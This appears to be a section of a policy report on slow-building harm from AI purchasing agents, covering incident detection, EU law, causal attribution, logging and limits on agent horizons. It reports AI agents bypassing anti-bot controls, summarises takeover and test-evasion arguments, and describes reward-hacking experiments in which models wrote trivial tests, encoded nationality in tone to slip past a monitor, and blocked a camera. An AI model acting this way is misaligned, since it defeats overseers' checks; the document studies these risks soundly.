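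The count also depends on how much investigators have searched. In mid-September, a person briefed on the matter told Seetharaman and colleagues that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents, and the number kept rising as staff read more logs. The rising count doesn't show that the agents were behaving worse in September than in June. Delays in discovery can also make a steady problem look like it is shrinking. Suppose agents cause ten incidents every month, and investigators find three of each month's incidents in each of the following three months. At the end of September, they would know of nine incidents from June, six from July and three from August. Investigators should therefore compare months after equal amounts of searching, and chart incidents by the date they happened.

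Seetharaman and colleagues report that outsiders found many of the incidents before OpenAI did. The research group Transluce, for example, discovered that agents had bypassed anti-bot controls at an Australian health institute. People outside a company can see effects that aren't obvious from its own logs. The hospitals should give suppliers, clinics and other buyers an easy way to report problems, and have someone other than the agent read the reports.

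This case is strong evidence that a leading AI company can fail to notice its own agents' actions for months, but much weaker evidence of harm that builds up slowly. The intrusions took hours or days and left records at the time, so only their discovery was late. A similar search of the hospital agent's records would find no forbidden actions that explain a glove maker's decline.

Keeping records is still worthwhile, and the hospitals could do it cheaply. At 200 orders a day and about 30 steps per order, the agent takes about 2.2 million steps a year. If each step produces 20 kilobytes of text, a year's records fill about 44 gigabytes, less than a millionth of what OpenAI has to search.

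### What EU law requires after release

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a written plan for monitoring them after release, and to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, this includes how a system interacts with other AI systems, which could matter when several buyers' agents share a market. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it and tell the provider about serious incidents.

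Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act's definition covers incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Because these deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, a company that discovers in September what its system did in June can still meet them. Pressure to discover incidents quickly therefore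 has to come from Article 72 rather than from the reporting rule.

These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

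Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026.

The hospital agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because buying medical supplies isn't on the Act's list. Even if the rules applied, a glove maker's closure would be hard to classify as a serious incident, although a patient's death during a shortage would qualify. High-risk systems' logs must generally be kept for at least six months, which is too short for slow harm. With contracts of up to two years and a latency of 18 months, the hospitals should keep the agent's records for at least three and a half years.

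## Establishing what caused a harm that built up slowly

Suppose the shortage chart has triggered an alarm, and the hospitals now have 12 shortages a week instead of 10. The agent caused the rise if there would still have been 10 a week without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agent, so the hospitals have to estimate it. Even a good estimate of the total can leave the cause of each shortage uncertain.

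### Two shortages in twelve

Assume for now that ten is the right baseline. The attributable share, the proportion of the harm that would not have happened without the agent, is

(12 − 10) / 12 = 1/6

If nothing distinguishes one shortage from another, there is a 17% chance that the agent caused any given one, so it probably didn't cause that one. Over a year, though, it caused about 104 of the 624 shortages. Luck can't plausibly explain the extra 104, because a normal year's total of 520 would typically vary by only about 23 if shortages occur independently.

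When a harm becomes *R* times as common, the attributable share is 1 − 1/*R*, which exceeds one half only when the harm more than doubles. The agent would be more likely than not to have caused any given shortage only if the hospitals had more than 20 shortages a week.

The hospitals should record the item and supplier for each shortage, because this can help narrow down which shortages the agent caused. Suppose glove shortages rose from one a week to three, while shortages of everything else stayed at nine a week. In that case, the agent caused two in three glove shortages and none of the other shortages.

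The rise in shortages also gives only the minimum number that the agent caused. If the agent prevents three of the 10 old shortages and causes five new ones, the total still rises only to 12, but the agent caused five of those 12.

### Late harm, shared harm and people's reactions

A long delay gives other causes time to act. If events that could close a glove maker, such as a fire or a lost export contract, happen once a year on average, the chance of at least one is 2% in a week and 78% in 18 months.

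A different problem arises when several agents contribute to the same harm. Suppose a glove maker sells $2.5 million a year and needs $2 million to survive, and three agents working for unrelated buyers each move $300,000 of orders elsewhere. Sales fall to $1.6 million and the maker closes. If any one of the agents had not moved its orders, sales would have been $1.9 million and the maker would still have closed. The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the agent. By that test, none of the three caused the closure, although together they did.

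An assessor can apply the test to the group instead. To divide the effect, the assessor can add the agents one at a time in every possible order and see which one pushes the maker into a loss. The second agent added always does, and each agent comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the effect. Economists call this share the Shapley value. Dividing the effect this way is reasonable, but it doesn't reveal any further fact about who caused what.

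People's reactions are often part of the effect. If a few missed deliveries lead nurses to stockpile gloves, the stockpiling causes more shortages. These shortages count towards the agent's total, because the nurses wouldn't have stockpiled without it. But if stockpiling accounts for 0.8 of the two extra shortages a week, the hospitals could prevent that share by stopping the stockpiling, without changing the agent. People may also react early. If a manufacturer hears about the agent and dismisses staff before it starts, the "before" period will be worse than it would otherwise have been, so a before-and-after comparison will understate the harm.

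### Estimating the year without the agent

The best estimates require planning before launch. In a staggered introduction, the hospitals could form four groups of five and start the agent in one group every six months, in random order. The groups still waiting serve as the comparison. This design works poorly for slow harm. If a harm takes 18 months to appear, it would first appear in the first group at month 18, when the last group starts using the agent and no hospitals are left for comparison.

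Holding some sites back avoids this. If human buyers keep purchasing for five randomly chosen hospitals for three years, the comparison lasts three years, but those hospitals forgo whatever they would have saved.

If nobody planned a comparison, the hospitals can still subtract the change at similar hospitals from their own, as in the example of the factory fire. Economists call this difference-in-differences. If weekly shortages went from 10 to 12 where the agent buys and from 8 to 8.5 elsewhere, the agent's effect is 1.5 extra shortages a week, and the attributable share is 1.5/12, or 12.5%. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agent. Similar trends in earlier years make this more believable but can't prove it.

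Shared suppliers can spoil any of these comparisons, and the error can go either way.

| What happens in the shared market | Hospitals with the agent | Hospitals without it | Effect that the comparison shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A glove maker closes and everyone runs short | 10 → 12 | 10 → 11.5 | 0.5 more shortages |
| The agent orders first and takes scarce stock | 10 → 9 | 10 → 11 | 2 fewer shortages |

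The first comparison misses most of the harm. The second makes the agent look very good, although with equal numbers of hospitals on each side, the agent has only moved shortages from one side to the other. In a staggered introduction, the early groups can damage suppliers before the later groups start, which makes the later groups' baselines unreliable.

The remedy is to randomise whole regions that share few suppliers, but there are seldom many such regions. With six regions, there are 20 ways to choose the three that get the agent, so even if all three did worse than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. A vendor or a health ministry could run such a trial, but one group of hospitals could not. A larger version could give the agent to 20% of hospitals in some regions and 80% in others. Comparing hospitals without the agent across the two kinds of region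 would then measure the spill-over.

### What the logs must hold

These designs can show that the agent caused a hundred shortages without showing how. For that, investigators need its records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes into three groups, which a wrong pack size can illustrate:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. Its software might cut off long catalogue entries.
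- **Contextual factors** come from the task, tools and information. A supplier's page might list boxes and cases under one code.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, such as treating a case as a box. The term doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

One mistake can involve all three. To separate them, investigators need the inputs and outputs of every component, the model's written reasoning, the state of each tool before and after use, the exact model version, and a log of changes to the system. The written reasoning is useful but doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

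Many logs aren't kept long enough to trace a harm that built up slowly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could have nothing stored. The paper recommends longer storage when harm is more likely or more serious, for example when agents make purchases. Investigators also need the same model to rerun an incident. The vendor may have withdrawn it 18 months later, so the hospitals should agree on continued access in the contract.

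Recording each component's inputs as well as its outputs makes it easier to find the step that caused a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with records of everything each component received and of the system's configuration. An AI investigator found the faulty step in 30% of runs when given the full records and in 17% when given only the outputs. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised the rate to 33%.

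### Tracing a failure to a step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) turns the counterfactual question into a test that can be applied to logs. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

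GPT-4o then tried to find the same answers. It identified the agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once (53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing) and the step most accurately when it read one step at a time (14.2%, compared with about 12%). On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero. The methods were more useful in aggregate, since all of them correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors overall.

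Several recent studies update these figures. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave logs from the same set to newer models. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected much longer runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six leading models to find the first mistake in software and computer-use tasks.

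| Study | Logs | Best result for the agent or role | Best result for the exact step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Same set, short logs (about 9 steps) | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Same set, long logs (about 29 steps) | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 failures with full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
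| *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140 failures (about 156 steps) | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software tasks | Not measured | 26.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Computer-use tasks | Not measured | 32.3% |

Models have improved on the 2025 set, but they still miss the exact step in most long runs. The 51.1% for roles is only 10.8 points above the 40.3% from always naming the most common culprit for each type of task. Better training may help more than a bigger model. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on labelled mistakes, and it located mistakes better than all six leading models.

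The rows use different definitions of the step at fault. Suppose an agent records the wrong pack size at step 3 and a checking agent approves it at step 9. *LongRCA Bench* would choose step 3, where the uncorrected error entered. Chen, Wang and colleagues would choose step 9, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker missed the error.

People also disagree about which step caused a failure. In *LongRCA Bench*, two annotators chose the same step in only 40.3% of comparisons, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. It concludes that models do much better than single-answer tests suggest, and recommends collecting several plausible explanations and ranking steps by how many experts blame them. This approach is sensible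 for ambiguous failures, but ambiguity can't explain all the low scores. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well on the first mistake, yet the leading models found it in fewer than a third of runs.

Some labels also give the wrong cause. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 longer failures in the 2025 set ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to a different agent.

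A glove maker's closure has no decisive step, because changing any one of the year's 73,000 orders would have left the maker just as likely to close. The logs can show when orders moved and the reasons the agent recorded. To learn the orders' combined effect, the hospitals have to change the whole buying policy, either in the field or in the simulations that separate the agent from its setting.

### Identifying whose agent acted

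When several buyers' agents share a market, investigators first have to know which agent placed each order. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, such as one chat session, because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose linking the identifier to a person or company that can be held accountable for the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and release it for legal action.

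In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that identifiers should generally be optional, to limit surveillance, but that a bank or supplier could demand one before a high-stakes transaction. They warn that criminals would have strong reasons to forge identifiers.

Adoption is at an early stage. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven published stable identifiers that a website could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. China introduced its first connectivity standard for agents in June, with what Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, describes as digital ID cards. Engineers were still discussing how to identify agents and trace delegated authority at a recent internet standards meeting, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We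 Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

Identifiers would help the glove maker discover that three customers who left in the same month all used one vendor's agent, but they wouldn't show that those departures closed the business. Chan, Wei and colleagues exclude diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment from their proposal.

### How the law treats slow harm

American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the claimant's harm. If the attributable share is one sixth, every claim over a single shortage would fail. If each shortage costs $3,000, the agent does $312,000 of damage a year and its owner pays nothing. If shortages rose to 25 a week, the share would be 60%, and the owner could have to pay for all of them, including the 40% that would have happened anyway. Paying each claimant in proportion to the attributable share would make the total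 correct in both cases, but it would compensate people the agent never harmed and pay too little to those it did.

Courts have divided liability proportionally in a related problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over a tumour she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

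Market-share liability helps when a product is known to have caused the harm but its maker is unknown. The hospitals' shortages present the opposite problem, because everyone knows whose purchasing agent was involved but not which shortages it caused. The rule also suited DES because the companies' pills were interchangeable, whereas two purchasing agents may treat suppliers very differently.

Time limits on lawsuits are another obstacle. If the limit ran from the day an agent placed an order, a claim could expire before anyone noticed the damage. Many courts therefore count from when the injured person discovered the harm, or reasonably should have. In *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), the US Supreme Court allowed a claim by a railway worker who had breathed in silica dust for about 30 years, although no single day's dust had made him ill.

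The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products combines a discovery rule with a final deadline. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Several provisions make slow or complicated harm easier to prove:

- **Disclosure:** once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
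- **Causation:** if a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- **Complexity:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what is missing is likely.
- **Other people's actions:** a company's liability doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed to the damage.

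Defendants can rebut the presumptions. The directive doesn't put a number on "likely", but a one-in-six chance would probably not be enough.

Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. The longer limit suits a disease that develops unnoticed. It probably wouldn't cover a patient injured by a shortage in the eleventh year, because the injury was immediate even though the shortage took years to develop. A substantial modification of the product starts a new ten-year period, which could matter for an agent whose vendor changes it often.

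The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data not used purely for professional purposes. A patient hurt during a shortage might have a claim if the agent was defective. The glove maker has no claim for its lost sales, and the clinics have none for the higher prices they now pay. They would have to rely on other law, such as the competition rules that renters used against RealPage. Competition cases usually require proof of coordination or abuse of market power, and choosing the cheapest gloves every day is not evidence of either.

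## Limiting how far ahead and how long an agent may act

Courts rarely compensate a glove maker that loses customers to a cheaper rival, so anyone who thinks the risk is too high has to act before the harm occurs. Governments could ban some agents, developers could train agents to plan less far ahead, and the hospitals could restrict what their own agent may sign, spend and remember.

### A ban on the most capable planners

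Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose the strictest limit. They argue that governments should forbid developers to build long-term planning agents capable of escaping human control, and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

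An agent that maximises reward gains by taking away people's power to withhold that reward. Cohen assumes that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, gathers information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, can easily experiment with its own reward signal, and doesn't rule out in advance that seizing the signal would be worthwhile. He expects such an agent to take control if it finds a way, and then to keep using resources to make interruption less likely, because that risk never reaches zero. Cohen and colleagues hold that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and resist control, whether or not they were trained with reinforcement learning.

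They also think that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. An agent given a real chance to escape may take it, and a simulated chance works as a test only if the agent believes it is real. Suppose 10 of 100 agents are dangerous, meaning they would escape if they could, and a simulation catches every dangerous agent that believes it is real. If half of the dangerous agents recognise the simulation and behave well, 5 of the 95 agents that pass are dangerous. If all of them recognise it, all 100 agents pass and the regulator learns nothing from the test. Cohen warns that such tests could succeed for years, in hundreds of papers, and then fail on the first agents that can recognise them.

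Current agents sometimes suspect they are being tested, which can make them behave better or worse, but testing still reveals a lot of bad behaviour. The argument is therefore much stronger for future agents than for those the hospitals can buy today.

To enforce the ban, Cohen would write the definition into law, list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control, and estimate the computing power needed to train an agent that has them. Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, and relax the rules once researchers know how to make capable planners safe.

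Cohen concedes that the ban would stop some harmless agents and that computing power is a crude measure. There may be a more serious problem with the measure. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that agents get much of their planning ability from computation they do while working, which a limit on training doesn't cover. The exemption for imitators is also of limited help, because developers now train most agents with reinforcement learning on top of imitation. Cohen already described the chatbots of 2024 as a hybrid of the two.

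A ban also works only if every capable country keeps to it. Chan and colleagues doubt that total bans on highly autonomous military systems would last, and suggest that stopping the technology from spreading beyond a few advanced users may be easier. Thorstad's objection applies here too, since an incentive to take control doesn't show that a trained system would act on it. The best argument for the ban is that nobody could undo the outcome it aims to prevent, so even a small chance of that outcome may justify waiting. The ban would not protect the glove makers, who could go out of business because of an agent that compares only today's prices.

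### Counting steps, measuring agency or protecting sectors

Osogami would regulate how long an agent may act without consulting a person. In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. After *T* actions, it must consult a person or stop. Developers would tell a regulator which actions the agent can take, how they count those actions, and what evidence supports the limit. They could exclude internal reasoning and count only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software.

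The rule is attractive mainly because people can count actions without understanding the agent's goal or observing the whole world. Its weakness is that the evidence for each extension can take a long time to gather. If harm takes 18 months to appear, a regulator needs at least 18 months of records before raising the limit. Even if the limit doubled each time, going from 100 actions to 100,000 would take ten doublings, or 15 years. Osogami wants autonomy to expand slowly, but companies would press regulators to accept shorter trials, which would miss the late harm. He also has no solution for agents that work together by accident, as purchasing agents in one market might.

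Boddy and Joseph propose that regulators limit measured agency, with a ceiling for all agents and lower limits in sensitive uses. An agent in critical infrastructure might have to show little independence and few fixed preferences but keep its persistence so that it stays reliable. They also suggest that insurers charge more for agents with more agency. Insurance pricing could work well for the $50,000 accounting bill, but it would do little for the glove maker, which probably has no claim for an insurer to pay.

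Chan and colleagues suggest barring systems above a certain threshold of agency from sectors such as energy, finance, health care, criminal justice and the military. This would be easier to enforce than a worldwide ban. Their list is only illustrative, but it leaves out housing, the sector in their main example.

Three cases show how the rules would differ in practice. In the table, the limit is 1,000 actions, and each order or rent counts as one.

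| Rule | Agent that signs a ten-year lease in 12 steps | Hospital purchasing agent | RealPage's rent-setting software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on capable long-term planners | Allowed, unless it could escape control | Allowed, unless it could escape control | Allowed |
| Limit on actions in a row | Allowed | Needs a person every five days | Needs a person after 1,000 automatically accepted rents |
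| Limit on measured agency | Depends on the model's score | Depends on the model's score | Not covered, since the method is for language models |
| Threshold for sensitive sectors | Probably allowed | Barred if it exceeds the threshold for health care | Allowed, unless regulators add housing |

None of the four rules looks at how long a commitment lasts, so the lease could pass all of them.

### Training an agent on near effects only

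A developer can also shorten the horizon during training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy whose early steps set up the later ones. The two kinds of training choose actions that maximise different sums:

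Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing the action's results. The agent therefore gains nothing from a long plan unless each step looks useful to the overseer, and it relies on people for the foresight that training does not provide.

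The researchers compared the two methods in three settings and used the same rewards for both. Because only the horizon differed, the experiments test the causal claim that the trials of shops and shortcuts did not settle.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered very little, and then for the share of them that its code passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on high-quality held-out tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

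The second setting was a loan decision. The model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

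The ordinarily trained model scored higher than that without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants, who should be rejected according to the data, in a more negative tone than Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

Both of these tasks have only two steps. The third, a simulated grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera, let the researchers vary the horizon from 1 step to 50. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the task. But the agent earned 1 point per box, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. It lost only 0.01 points per step, so a second box was worth up to 100 extra steps, twice the length of the task. Only a horizon too short to reach the second box could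 make blocking the camera look worse than pushing in one box.

With accurate approval, the agent with a horizon of one step did what the researchers intended, and cheating became more common as the horizon grew. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good results without cheating. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons became safe. The researchers also used MONA to retrain an agent that at first cheated every time.

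A fourth setting gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't settle on it, perhaps because the training was harder to get right. This was the only setting with several agents, so the experiments provide no evidence that longer horizons lead agents to form cartels.

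The other three settings are good evidence that a longer training horizon can cause harmful strategies, including in language models. They don't show how often this happens, since the researchers built each setting so that cheating could earn more reward. The researchers also varied how far ahead training counts rewards, which isn't quite the same as how far ahead the finished agent plans. A model can still learn to plan from human text, and MONA only removes the reward for unwanted plans. A shorter horizon also isn't always better. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91.

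Approval is also easy to get wrong. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision of a second, unchanging model that read the summary. The agent learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and the cheating returned. If the hospitals' vendor used MONA, a manager would have to rate each order before seeing its results. A bonus for savings six months later would bring back the long horizon.

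*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces the overseer with two trained models, one that estimates how likely a step is to belong to the intended behaviour and one that estimates how likely it is to belong to cheating. This is cheaper than asking people, but somebody has to provide examples of cheating first, whereas a major advantage of MONA is that it works against cheats nobody has noticed.

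Even when MONA works, the agent won't learn good strategies whose value its overseer can't see, like the famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that first looked like a blunder. MONA also can't prevent a harmful act that takes a single step, such as signing a bad contract that the overseer likes. Farquhar and colleagues thought the method probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. In 2026, OpenAI failed for weeks to act on its agents' messages, which gives some reason to doubt that advice.

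Cohen has designed an agent with an even stricter limit, which he described to the Center for AI Policy. It works in a sealed room with one person and tries to maximize only the reward in the current episode. When the person presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect the reward. He admits that such an agent couldn't deal with the economy at high speed. A purchasing agent couldn't work this way at all, because it has to send orders outside the room.

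### How notes defeat a cap

Hospitals can't retrain a vendor's model, but they can cap the length of its runs. In the earlier break-even example, ten steps of gathering resources raised later output by 5%, which increases total output only if the run lasts more than 210 steps. A cap of 200 steps should therefore remove the incentive to gather, because the agent produces 200 units if it works throughout and 190 × 1.05 = 199.5 if it gathers first.

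Now suppose the agent's notes pass the resource, or the plan for using it, to the next run.

| | Output if it only works | Output if it gathers first | Gain from gathering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run of 200 steps | 200 | 199.5 | −0.5 |
| Two runs, with everything cleared in between | 400 | 399.5 | −0.5 |
| Two runs, with the notes kept | 400 | 409.5 | +9.5 |

With the notes, two capped runs work like one run of 400 steps if the agent's goal includes the next run's output. Even if it doesn't, the agent can have a reason to continue a half-finished plan in the next run. If nine of the ten gathering steps are already complete, finishing the last one brings a benefit after only 21 steps.

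Osogami raises a similar problem with limits on computation, since an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another. The problem also affects his own limit on actions. Clearing the agent's notes doesn't always solve it, because if the agent has raised its spending limit in the purchasing system, the higher limit remains.

The hospitals could keep useful facts, such as prices and delivery times, and delete the agent's plans. They should store the facts in fixed fields instead of free text, because the loan experiment showed that a model can learn to pass information to its next step in wording that looks innocent to a monitor. The agent would lose some useful knowledge, such as which supplier tends to exaggerate.

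The cap also needs a margin for error. If gathering raises output by 6% instead of 5%, the break-even point falls to 177 steps and the 200-step cap is too long. A cap has one advantage over discounting, because discounting never reduces the weight of later rewards to zero, and a large enough reward could still attract the agent.

### Expiring authority, spending caps and long contracts

An expiring mandate gives the agent authority until a fixed date, after which a person must renew it. This is safer than a right to switch the agent off, because the authority ends even if everyone forgets about it. For the hospital agent, making a supplier dependent takes 600 days to pay off, so a one-year mandate removes the incentive if the agent's goal excludes savings made after the mandate ends. The expired mandate could still allow repeat orders from existing suppliers at existing prices, so that wards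 stay supplied if a renewal is late.

But an expiry date also brings back the problem of contracts that start cheap and become expensive, because the agent has no reason to count costs that arise after its mandate ends.

A person should therefore approve any contract that outlasts the next review date. Shorter mandates require more approvals. If the agent signs six-month contracts evenly through the year, half of them outlast a one-year mandate and all outlast a three-month one. Very short mandates could leave managers with so many contracts to approve that they stop reading them. The rule should also count automatic renewals and add up contracts with the same supplier, or the agent could replace one long commitment with several short ones.

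A $1,000 spending cap would have stopped the accounting agent after about 300 calls, a little over a minute into a loop that cost $50,000. But a cap can also block an urgent purchase, so the agent needs a quick way to ask for a higher limit.

Protecting the glove makers requires a limit on where the agent spends money, because no spending cap would save them. Each of the three more expensive makers needs $500,000 a year from the hospitals to stay open. If the agent must leave them that much, it can still move $1.5 million of orders to the cheapest maker and save $30,000 a year instead of $60,000. The hospitals give up $30,000 a year to avoid a price rise that would cost them about $360,000 a year. A guaranteed share could tempt the protected makers to raise their prices, so the guarantee should apply only while a maker charges, say, no more than 5% above the lowest offer.

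### Which limits reach the agent and which reach its setting

Limits on the agent change what it can gain or do. Limits on the setting change how its actions add up, whatever it is trying to achieve. The hospitals could compare them against the two explanations for the closures:

| Limit | Acts on | If the agent is trying to make a supplier dependent | If cheap daily orders are closing the makers |
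| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on capable planners | Agent | Helps only against the most capable agents | No help |
| MONA | Agent | Removes the reward for it, unless the overseer approves | Helps if the overseer considers competition |
| Capped runs with cleared notes | Agent | Removes the incentive if the cap is short enough | No help |
| Cap on total spending | Agent | Little help | No help |
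| Expiring mandate | Both | Removes the incentive if later savings don't count | Helps if the reviewer checks each maker's sales |
| Approval of long contracts | Both | Takes away an important tool | Helps if contracts are what shuts rivals out |
| Minimum orders for each maker | Setting | Limits how far the agent can concentrate orders | Prevents the closures |

If the hospitals don't know which explanation is right, they could start with minimum orders, a one-year mandate and approval of long contracts. Together these address both explanations at a modest cost, and none requires access to the model. Shortening the agent's horizon without adding minimum orders could make the problem worse, because an agent that plans three years ahead might have kept a rival maker in business to hold prices down.

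The minimum orders protect the makers only from the hospitals' own agent. The region's clinics and care homes buy $1.5 million of gloves a year from each maker. If the clinics and care homes adopt the same model and it moves their orders too, the other three makers will close even with $500,000 each from the hospitals. Only the vendor or a regulator could prevent that, by limiting how much of a region's buying one model controls.
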